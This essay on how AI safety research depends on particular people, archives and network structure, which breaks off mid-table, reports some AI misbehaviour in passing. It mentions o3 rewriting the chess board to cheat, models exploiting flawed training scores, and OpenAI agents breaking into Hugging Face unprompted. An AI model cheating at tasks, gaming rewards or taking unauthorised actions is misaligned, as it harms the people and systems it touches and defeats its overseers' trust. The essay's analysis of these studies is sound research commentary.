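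## Which people and records does AI safety depend on?

AI safety is a young field, and most of the people who started its research programmes are still working. A newcomer who wonders why an approach failed can often ask someone who was there. That gets harder when people change jobs, sign confidentiality agreements or burn out. Headcounts don't measure how much the field depends on what these people remember, and author lists measure it badly, so most of the evidence comes from a few cases in which someone closely identified with a research agenda left.

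### Paul Christiano's moves

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

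His work at OpenAI easily survived his departure. He had contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then use the second model's scores to train the first. The method was public and made chatbots more useful, so OpenAI and its competitors all had a reason to keep developing it.

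The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a harder test, because its research is theoretical and no product depends on it. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, ran ARC while Christiano was in government. In 2025 a colleague wrote on ARC's blog that its theoretical progress was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. This is an insider's impression, and ARC might have moved even faster with Christiano there, but it suggests that the organisation hadn't stalled.

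ARC did change direction, however. Since 2025 it has concentrated on finding more efficient ways than random sampling to estimate how a neural network will behave, according to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of its current agenda. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting the results, which works badly for rare disasters. If a model produces a catastrophic output once in a billion tries, a developer who tests it a million times has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's structure. Christiano therefore returned to a working organisation whose research plan had changed somewhat since he left.

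METR also began as an ARC project. It later became a separate organisation and one of the largest in McAleese's table of technical AI safety organisations. Its founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies, so it never relied on Christiano alone for experience.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he still works at CAISI one day a week. But the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His NIST staff page from the institute's early days, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, describes his job as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models. So the government can still ask for his advice, but not on model evaluations, the main work it hired him to do.

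CAISI also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Its other staff can presumably run the tests, and Christiano had stayed through a change of administration and a reorganisation. But CAISI lost its director and most of its best-known scientist's time in the same year, so it has fewer people who remember why it tests models the way it does.

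Christiano's forecasts suggest how much ARC's survival matters. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses by someone who has just chosen to lead the project. But if they are roughly right, the field depends heavily on a small organisation whose leader now divides his time between it and two others.

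### A bus factor for one agenda

The bus factor is another way to measure how much ARC depends on particular people. For software, one common method is to identify who wrote each file, then count how many main authors must be removed, one by one, before more than half the files have no author left. A research agenda has no comparable files, but its posts usually list the contributors.

One ARC post describes joint work with Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Mike Winer, Victor Lecomte and Christiano. Another describes work by people including Zihao Chen, Robinson, David Matolcsi, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar. Of these ten people, only Robinson is named in both posts. The number of departures that would stop the work depends on how many contributors each project needs.

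| Assumption | Departures that stop one project | Departures that stop both |
|---|---|---|
| Any one contributor can continue the project | 5 | 10 |
| At least half must remain | 3 | 6 |
| Every contributor is essential | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the project with five contributors stops when three leave, and the one with six stops when four leave. Robinson counts towards both, so stopping both projects takes 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 departures. In the last row, losing Robinson alone is enough.

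A range of 1 to 10 is too wide to be of much use. We can't tell from the lists who had the central idea, who could repeat the proofs or who helped for a fortnight. The second list includes visitors and outside collaborators, some of whom may have little to do with ARC now. The first is incomplete because it leaves out whoever wrote the post. The method also ignores people who only gave advice, such as Geoffrey Irving and Jess Riedel, who are thanked for comments in the first post. Oettl's study of immunologists suggests that losing such people can lower the quality of other people's work.

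Actual departures are more informative. ARC continued while Christiano was mostly elsewhere, and Matolcsi has left too, which makes the bottom row look too pessimistic. Unusually for a departing researcher, Matolcsi also published a detailed account of what might be wrong with the agenda. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC commented on one of his posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of his questions than in 2025. The posts therefore preserve the objections well, but relying on them alone would give an out-of-date picture of the research.

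### MIRI outlives its research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has survived many changes of leader and plan. Its main technical programme from 2013 was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into new alignment research that involved more engineering. It then spent several years looking for a better plan.

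By 2023 MIRI's leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Many readers welcomed this. One objected that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

MIRI closed its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. The researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue independently, so the field didn't lose them, but the move disrupted research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that the decision process, and then grant applications and job-hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. He still had no funding in August.

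Agent foundations is also difficult to hand over. A MATS advertisement for a project with a mentor called Abram, presumably Demski, describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone with great depth in one and almost none in the other could still be an acceptable fit. But a philosopher with little mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. If one applicant in ten were strong enough in each skill, and the two skills were unrelated, only one in a hundred would be strong enough in both. The topic already had only eight full-time equivalents in McAleese's table.

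A funder who tracked MIRI's total budget, or even its research budget, could easily have missed the end of a programme that had run for more than a decade. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its peak of $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. It projected $2.3 million for "Research" in 2026, but that category now contains most of its governance work, and only a small amount of technical alignment research remains.

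MIRI didn't know how many former donors would support its new plan to work on communications and governance. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in just over $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI could absorb the shortfall because it had about $10 million in reserves. Demski and his colleagues had no comparable reserves once they were on their own.

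### The AI Objectives Institute after its founder's death

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for helping to encrypt the web, died suddenly in September 2022. He had recently founded the AI Objectives Institute, which aims to steer AI and economic systems towards human flourishing. *A privacy hero's final wish* (Greenberg, 2023) described the institute as carrying out Eckersley's vision.

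The entrepreneur Deger Turan took over the AI Objectives Institute, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course-correct AI development* (2023). Under Turan, the institute developed Talk to the City, a platform that helps under-resourced communities communicate with the officials who serve them. Turan left in 2024 to run the forecasting company Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, so the institute lost its second leader within about two years.

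The institute carried on after its founder's death. It gained non-profit status in 2024, and Reletter's directory entry, *AOI's Newsletter*, lists issues from December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026. Three newsletters in 14 months are not much evidence about the quality of its work.

Its broad mission probably helped, because a successor can pursue "human flourishing" in many ways but can't finish someone else's proof without understanding it. That breadth also makes it hard to know what Eckersley would have done differently. In a tribute in *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)* (2022), Orpheus Lummis recalls discussing current and possible projects with him in late July, weeks before he died. Some of those plans may exist only in the memories of people who discussed them with him.

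### Burnout and the work behind the research

Former colleagues can still call someone who moves from ARC to a government institute, but someone who leaves because of burnout may not want to talk and probably didn't spend their last month writing careful notes.

In a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. These results don't give a turnover rate for AI safety, because the sample was small and self-selected, many respondents may have worked on other causes, and people who consider leaving may not leave. But even if the true figures were half as high, burnout would be a more common threat to the field's institutional memory than the sudden death of a leading scientist.

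Key people can be administrators as well as researchers. The founders of small research groups tend to be researchers, and they often end up handling contracts, hiring and fundraising too. If such a founder leaves, the group can lose both its scientific leader and the only person who knows how to pay the staff. Christiano seems aware of this, as ARC is hiring a chief of staff to take over the communication, funding and project management that would otherwise fall to him.

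### The forums as an archive

A company's reasons for changing its research are often easier to find on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, than in conference papers. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, part of a yearly series on who is working on what, lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind. At least three of them appeared as forum posts explaining why the company's interpretability team changed direction. In one, the team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features, and said it was giving them lower priority.

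The non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, but the sites share the same system, so the two versions of a post are not independent copies. A serious technical failure or the collapse of Lightcone could affect both sites at once.

Other copies exist, mostly because someone wanted a more convenient way to read the posts. GreaterWrong displays LessWrong posts in a simpler format, but it gets them from LessWrong. The Nonlinear Library turned posts, including Demski's, into podcasts. A personal website has a copy of the tributes to Eckersley and their comments. Together these would probably save the best-known posts. Obscure posts are more at risk, and nobody would remember to look for them.

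Comments on posts matter too. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warned that existing methods might "break down", and a reader replied that they were already failing to align current models. Christiano then explained that he meant something narrower, that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. A podcast of the post would leave out this exchange, and without it a future reader could easily misunderstand his figure of 20% to 30%.

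History is also hard to follow on the forums, because new posts push old ones out of sight. The yearly reviews help, since comparing two of them shows which agendas have disappeared, though not necessarily why. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* goes back further. It records the launch of Flare, a programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI wants today.

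Textbooks, including one by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, last longer than websites and are much easier for newcomers to follow. But they tend to cover ideas that worked or are still debated, so they are unlikely to describe an approach that a few researchers quietly dropped years ago.

### What companies and non-profits keep private

AI companies began to restrict what their researchers could publish around 2022, as they turned their models into products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Another complaint was that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Former employees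 may have grievances, but one would expect these incentives in a company with a product to sell.

The public record can therefore be misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose 20 teams test a safety method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of getting a promising result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If teams publish only promising results, later researchers will probably see a success and no failures. DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders was valuable because it reported disappointing results, and it shows that companies sometimes publish them.

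Non-profits keep secrets as well. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, because it worried about speeding up dangerous AI. That was defensible at the time, but MIRI has since abandoned the programme, and outsiders still can't tell in much detail what it tried. A secrecy policy should probably set a date for deciding whether old failures are still dangerous to publish.

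### Reinventing known methods

The clearest complaint that AI safety researchers forget earlier work comes from natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language. Some researchers in that field told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

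This differs a little from the cases in mathematics, because the people who knew the methods were still publishing. The newcomers just didn't read their papers or meet them. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

The complaint is credible but hard to weigh, because Transformer's article doesn't name a method that researchers reinvented or estimate how much time they wasted. Some of the complaint may be about credit. Reinventing a method in a week does little harm, and an independent rediscovery is mild evidence that the method is sound. Repeating an old mistake is much worse. Transformer also describes a 2025 paper's argument that studies of "scheming" by AI systems risk repeating the errors of ape-language researchers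 some 50 years ago, whose hopes led them to read too much into what the animals did. Those lessons had been published in a literature that few AI researchers had any reason to read.

Contact between interpretability and language processing is improving, partly because interpretability students need supervisors, which has drawn some language-processing researchers into the subject. A supervisor who remembers the earlier work can tell a student about it before the student spends a month recreating it.

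### What AI tools can and can't recover

AI systems should help most with this sort of forgetting. A language model can read a description of a new idea and look for older work that resembles it, even when two fields use different names for the same method and a keyword search would fail. It can also piece together an argument scattered across years of posts and comments. Mathematicians might not have overlooked perpetuants for 70 years if they had been able to ask such a system whether anyone had counted these objects before.

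Short summaries are less useful as institutional memory. Alignment Research Feed summarises each new piece of safety research in one sentence. Its entry on David Johnston's April 2026 post about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it, gives the main result and warns that some of the estimates are unreliable. This helps a reader decide whether to open the post, but it isn't enough detail to repeat the work.

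A company could let an AI system search its private records, including old code, messages and failed experiments, which might help a new team understand what a dissolved one had done. Outsiders would benefit only if the company published the results. Better search could therefore widen the gap between what companies know about their past research and what the rest of the field knows.

No tool can retrieve what nobody wrote down, but AI may sometimes make it easier to find the answer again. If an AI agent can repeat a failed experiment overnight, it matters less that the original team left no notes. This should work well for proofs and small experiments, but it would work badly for a training run that cost millions of dollars, or for the kind of trust that Mikita Balesni had built up at rival companies.

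Research done by AI leaves better records, since an agent's logs can show every failed attempt as well as the one that worked. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the centre is hiring someone to automate more of its work. More automation may make ARC depend less on particular people and more on the companies that supply its models.

Christiano expects that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. They would then know which explanations of neural networks they had tried to find and where each attempt went wrong. An AI system could help them write this up in a few days, but they would have to do it before leaving for other jobs.

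## Does concentration make research better or worse?

Concentration makes a field easier to damage, but in most years no funder collapses and no institute closes. If researchers do much better work when they are close together, the gains in ordinary years could outweigh a large loss in a bad one. The evidence comes mostly from biomedicine and computer models, and the evidence on how much people produce together supports a different answer from the evidence on how often their results are right.

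### What people gain from being close together

Scientists who choose to work near each other probably have other things in common, so comparing neighbours with strangers would exaggerate the benefits of closeness. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration* avoids this problem with a field experiment that brought together a random selection of biomedical researchers interested in the same grant. Two researchers who met this way were almost 70% more likely to apply for the grant together.

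Any particular pair was still unlikely to apply together. A group of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs, so if each pair had a 0.5% chance of applying together without the meeting, one would expect about six joint applications without it and ten with it. The meeting had a larger effect on pairs that had written papers together before, worked in similar clinical areas or included a woman. Many of these people already worked fairly near each other, so being in the same city evidently doesn't guarantee that suitable collaborators will find each other.

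A joint application may not lead to a discovery. A Harvard team looked at citations instead, using 35,000 biomedical papers with at least one Harvard author, according to Harvard Magazine. Among papers with four or fewer authors, those whose authors all worked in one building received 45% more citations on average than those whose authors worked in different buildings, Harvard Medical School reported. Citations also tended to fall as the distance between the first and last authors grew. These are often a junior researcher and the head of the laboratory, so weaker supervision may partly explain the fall. But authors were not randomly assigned to buildings. If people save their best ideas for their own laboratory and do side projects with colleagues elsewhere, moving everyone into one building would raise citations by much less than 45%.

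In Waldinger's research on the Nazi dismissals, losing outstanding colleagues harmed doctoral students but not established scientists. Working in the same place may therefore matter most for people who are still learning and for collaborations that haven't started yet. Experienced scientists who already work together can probably do so at a distance.

Practical skills are also easier to learn in person. The British laser builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, although visits and phone calls were often enough. Personal contact makes it easier to trust people, too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he knew than "a random person from the internet". Hiring acquaintances saves a small organisation a lot of time, but it also leads the organisation to overlook capable strangers.

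AI safety researchers also cluster to get access to the most advanced models. According to Transformer, training one in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips. David Krueger, the AI professor, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study such models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Researchers need the company's permission to study its models, but they don't need to work near its engineers. OpenAI's plan to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company shows that it can give access to people it doesn't employ.

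A topic also needs enough people to find each other's mistakes. If the 11 people McAleese counted in AI control worked at 11 universities, each might be the only person in their department who could properly criticise a draft. Nobody has measured how many people this takes, but Oettl found that immunologists' work got worse after they lost a good source of advice, which suggests that such criticism is valuable.

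### Do close-knit groups get more things wrong?

People who often work together may also share mistakes. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with data from a large programme that used robots to test thousands of chemicals on human cells, and counted the claim as replicated if the programme found an effect in the same direction.

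That is an easy standard to meet, since 50.3% of the claims would be expected to replicate by chance. Overall, 55.6% did. Some of the failures were probably not errors, because a drug can affect one type of cell and not another. Among effects that were consistent across the robots' various conditions, 60.4% of the published claims had the right direction.

To study the role of communities, Danchev and colleagues took the 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a clear result from the robots. They measured how centralised the research on each claim was with the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. Here it is the average difference between two authors in how many papers they wrote on the claim, divided by twice the average number of papers per author.

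The Gini coefficient shows whether a few people dominate the work on a claim, however many people there are. Suppose three papers support a claim, and one professor wrote all of them, each with a different student. The four authors have 3, 1, 1 and 1 papers, an average of 1.5. Two authors picked at random, allowing the same person twice, differ by 0.75 papers on average. Dividing that by twice the average number of papers gives a coefficient of 0.75/3 = 0.25. If three separate pairs of authors had written the papers, everyone would have one paper and the coefficient would be zero. The Herfindahl index, by contrast, would be fairly high for three equal groups.

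They also scored how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. For example, if two papers have three authors each and share one, they have five authors in total and an overlap of 1/5. The independence score is one minus the average overlap across all pairs of papers, or 0.8 in this example.

Claims from centralised communities replicated less often. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a chance of about 52%. Claims also replicated more often when their supporting papers had separate authors, different methods or different references. In a statistical model that included all the factors, centralisation and the amount of published support largely accounted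 for the effects of the others.

A claim supported by many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. (eLife's press release, *Decentralising science may lead to more reliable results*, gives the replication rate for single-paper claims as 19%, but in the paper they replicated about 60% of the time, which was 19% more often than chance.) Papers that shared authors disagreed about the direction of an effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for papers by separate teams. A laboratory that repeats its own experiment tends to repeat its errors, and may be reluctant to publish a result that contradicts its earlier one.

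The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested another explanation on his blog, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?* Outside laboratories may prefer to study more robust results, leaving fragile claims to the group that first published them. Claims studied by many independent teams would then replicate more often even if decentralisation did nothing to improve them.

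James Evans replied that outside laboratories can't "magically know" which claims are right before they start. Valentin Danchev added that if centralised claims were simply fragile, one would expect papers on the same claim to contradict each other, but the papers almost always agreed. These replies make Gelman's explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because an outside laboratory could try a quick experiment, find nothing and move on without publishing, which would leave only the original group's papers in the record. Danchev conceded that the findings show an association and don't prove a cause.

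Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones, because people spend less effort on coordination. Suppose a close-knit community publishes 130 findings, of which 55% are right, while a looser one publishes 100, of which 75% are right. They produce about the same number of correct findings (72 and 75), but the close-knit community produces about 58 wrong ones, compared with 25. If other scientists can easily check the findings, the extra errors are just a nuisance. But in AI safety, a company might rely on a wrong finding when deciding whether to release a model.

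### How hearing everything can mislead a group

Even careful and honest researchers can mislead each other. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who can use an old treatment that everyone understands or test a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever seems more likely to be better. Only two of them initially favour the new treatment, so only those two produce evidence about it.

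The new treatment is better, but C and D both get slightly disappointing results. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who hears of such a result should multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, which means odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. After two disappointing results, D's odds are 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

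| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | If everyone hears both results | If everyone knows only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone hears both results, all four researchers fall below 0.5 and abandon the better treatment. They never find out they were wrong, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. If they don't share results, D keeps testing and may correct the mistake. The chance of two disappointing results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

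Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. Some groups were rings in which researchers heard only from their two neighbours, some were rings with an added person in the middle who exchanged results with everyone, and in others everyone heard from everyone. The plain ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment. The fully connected group was the least likely to, but it was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six people, having few connections was the best predictor of success. A hub did no harm beyond the connections it added, so the danger in this model is too much sharing rather than a dominant individual.

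The standard historical example of harm from too much sharing among scientists is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none, because his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. According to the usual story, his study persuaded everyone to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about 30 years for Robin Warren and Barry Marshall to revive it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and surgeons had an operation to reduce stomach acid that seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples of such harm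 will be hard to find.

The model's result is also less general than it first appeared. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reports the same simulations rerun with a wider range of settings. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With 1,000 patients per experiment, the new treatment cures one extra person on average, while the number cured typically varies by about 16 through chance alone. In a group of ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

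Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. Even with Zollman's nearly equal treatments, a fully connected group of 100 researchers found the better one in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. A ring of the same size found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Few fields would accept taking about 100 times as long to raise their chance of success by less than one percentage point.

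Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only when researchers are few, each collects little data and the options are hard to tell apart. AI safety as a whole is too large for this to matter much, but some of its topics may meet these conditions. Interpretability researchers don't produce evidence about whether a method of AI control works, so the relevant group for control is closer to 11 people than to 1,100. If two methods of control also differ only slightly in effectiveness, a few unlucky experiments might lead everyone to abandon the better one.

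Hiding results from each other would still be a strange solution. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer requiring more data before anyone reaches a conclusion, or having some researchers keep exploring an option that looks worse. In a related model with eight people, the fully connected group did better than the ring when its members tried the apparently worse option 35% of the time, but worse when they tried it only 5% of the time. Fully connected groups also do better in models where some members only want to persuade others of their own view, which is useful to know in a field where companies publish research about their own products.

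Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders are a good test of this advice. Publishing them could save other teams from wasting months on the same approach. But if every team had read the results and stopped at once, nobody would have discovered any mistake in them. The field benefits most if DeepMind publishes and at least one other group keeps working on the approach for a while.

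Good connections can also reduce how much people explore. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2022) analyses a model in which people can leave risky experiments to others and learn from the results. A well-connected group spreads knowledge faster but may produce less new knowledge.

Groups sometimes go wrong because people share too little of their evidence. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces a guess. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the first three people have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out your draw, and the second person's guess tips the evidence slightly towards red. You say "red" as well, and so does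 everyone after you who reasons the same way. A long row of identical guesses may therefore rest on two or three people's marbles, and the group would do better if everyone showed what they drew.

Something similar could happen with research topics. A newcomer who sees five respected groups working on interpretability might count five independent judgements in its favour, even if four of the groups had followed the first. If groups published their reasons for choosing a topic, including their doubts, this would be easier to spot.

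Zollman's review finds that laboratory experiments broadly support the idea that a variety of approaches helps groups solve difficult problems. The right number of connections between group members depends on the problem, and keeping a group diverse delays agreement even after the evidence is clear.

### The argument about insularity in AI safety

In a Transformer article on the field's insularity, Celia Ford argues that research gathers around a few small clusters when it should cover a wider range of approaches. Her main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained its appeal to academics more lightheartedly: "Students need advisors. Funders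 need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Interpretability is the largest topic in the field's conference papers. But most safety papers at those conferences have no visible connection to the field's own organisations or funders, so grantmakers' preferences probably don't fully explain the topic's popularity. Many researchers may find it interesting, or cheap to study on small public models. DeepMind's retreat from part of this work also suggests that a large group can change course when its results disappoint. Hendrycks may still be right that interpretability receives too much attention, but its popularity alone isn't enough to show that.

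*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Such stories were exciting, but nobody had worked out how often an ape that made thousands of signs would produce a striking combination by chance.

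The psychologist Herb Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild ones. He recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and analysed them statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the whole subject dried up.

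Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that credits models with human intentions. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which mainly shows that models follow instructions. In another, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as real cheating. But that study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which might just be mistakes. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had passed peer review. They praise the field for sharing its data and code, and they don't dismiss the risk of scheming.

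Summerfield and colleagues suggest that groupthink may partly explain why some experiments lacked proper controls, because a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers. This resembles the pattern in the drug–gene study, but Summerfield and colleagues did not measure the overlap or compare the papers with work by outsiders. Their evidence that controls were missing is therefore much stronger than their evidence about the cause.

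*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, and people who disagree about strategy can still share a blind spot about experiments, but the field is hard to describe as unanimous. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, the largest employer in McAleese's table, so some of the most thorough criticism has come from one of the field's biggest centres.

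The complaint about contrived scenarios has also weakened since 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any researcher having written a story to tempt them, which shows that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions outside a staged experiment. Determining whether they were scheming would still require the careful methods that Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

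### Is peer review too slow?

Researchers defend publishing informally mainly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Peer review in computer science also has problems, since some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

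These are good reasons to publish before the reviews arrive, but they don't explain why a team would avoid review altogether. A team can post its results and then submit the same paper to a conference. The extra time goes mostly into writing, which matters to someone who expects human-level AI within two years. The reasons people gave Krueger in 2023 also included not knowing how to write machine-learning papers. That has little to do with urgency, and an experienced co-author could fix it.

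The online forums offer faster and often very detailed criticism, but their weakness is limited participation. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps the quality of discussion high, but it may tend to exclude the people most likely to question shared assumptions.

The field is less separate from academia than it was when Krueger made his list. In 2026 ICLR and ICML accepted at least 150 safety papers connected to the field's own organisations, training programmes or funders, so many insiders evidently do find time for peer review. Peer review gives them comments from strangers, but a reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper is much less likely to find a hidden flaw than a rival team that repeats the experiment.

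Researchers in AI ethics could challenge assumptions that safety researchers take for granted, but each side has reasons to ignore the other. According to Roytburg and Miller's 2026 conference paper, some ethics researchers think that talk of future catastrophes distracts from people whom AI is already harming, and some engineers think that demands for justice are too vague to turn into a change in a model. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared research programmes and venues. These would probably work best on a narrow problem where both sides can agree on what counts as a good result, such as finding out why a model made a particular decision.

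### Distance is a poor cure for shared assumptions

The ape-language researchers worked in separate teams with different animals, and one team used tokens instead of signs. Yet they shared the hope that apes could learn language, and they tended to trust impressive anecdotes. Spreading them over more universities would not have helped. Someone exposed the problem by counting what the animals did in a complete set of recordings.

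The drug–gene study doesn't show that distance improves research either. It examined the papers' authors, methods and citations, but not how far apart the authors lived. Two laboratories on the same corridor can be independent in those ways, but laboratories that share a senior author are not, even if they are on different continents. If half of Berkeley's safety researchers moved to Toronto but kept their mentors, methods and main funder, the field would be less vulnerable to a change in American visa rules, but probably no better at noticing its mistakes.

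Some benefits of closeness don't require a shared office. A well-chosen meeting can start a collaboration, and researchers can learn many practical skills during a visit of a few weeks. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance, which is a good reason to keep training programmes in places with many experienced researchers. Companies decide who can use their private models, so moving to San Francisco doesn't help a researcher who has been refused access.

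Small topics are the hardest case. Splitting up the few people who work on AI control would deprive them of daily advice, and they would still read all of each other's results. They could instead stay together and agree that one or two will keep testing a method after the rest have given up on it, long enough to find out whether the early results were bad luck. A funder would have to accept that most of this work will confirm that the others were right to stop.

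## What would make the field more durable?

Power companies have worried about losing their experts for much longer than AI safety groups have. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity company in the American South, shrank from 53,000 employees in 1980 to fewer than 13,400 in 2006, while hiring very few young people. At one point about a third of its staff could retire within five years. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Kosilov, 2011) describes how TVA's nuclear group responded in 2000 by starting to score posts for the knowledge it would lose if the holder left. Other divisions followed by 2003.

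### Scoring posts for knowledge loss

Each post gets two numbers from 1 to 5, one for how soon the holder is likely to leave and one for how hard the holder would be to replace. Multiplying them gives a score from 1 to 25. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has since published the method for other plants in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. A 5 for departure means the employee will probably leave by the end of the next financial year, and a 1 means they will probably leave in the sixth year or later. A 5 for replacement means the employee has unique, undocumented knowledge that takes three to five years to acquire, and a 1 means outside recruits already have the skills.

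Here is the calculation for three invented posts at an AI safety organisation.

| Post | Departure | Replacement | Score | IAEA priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
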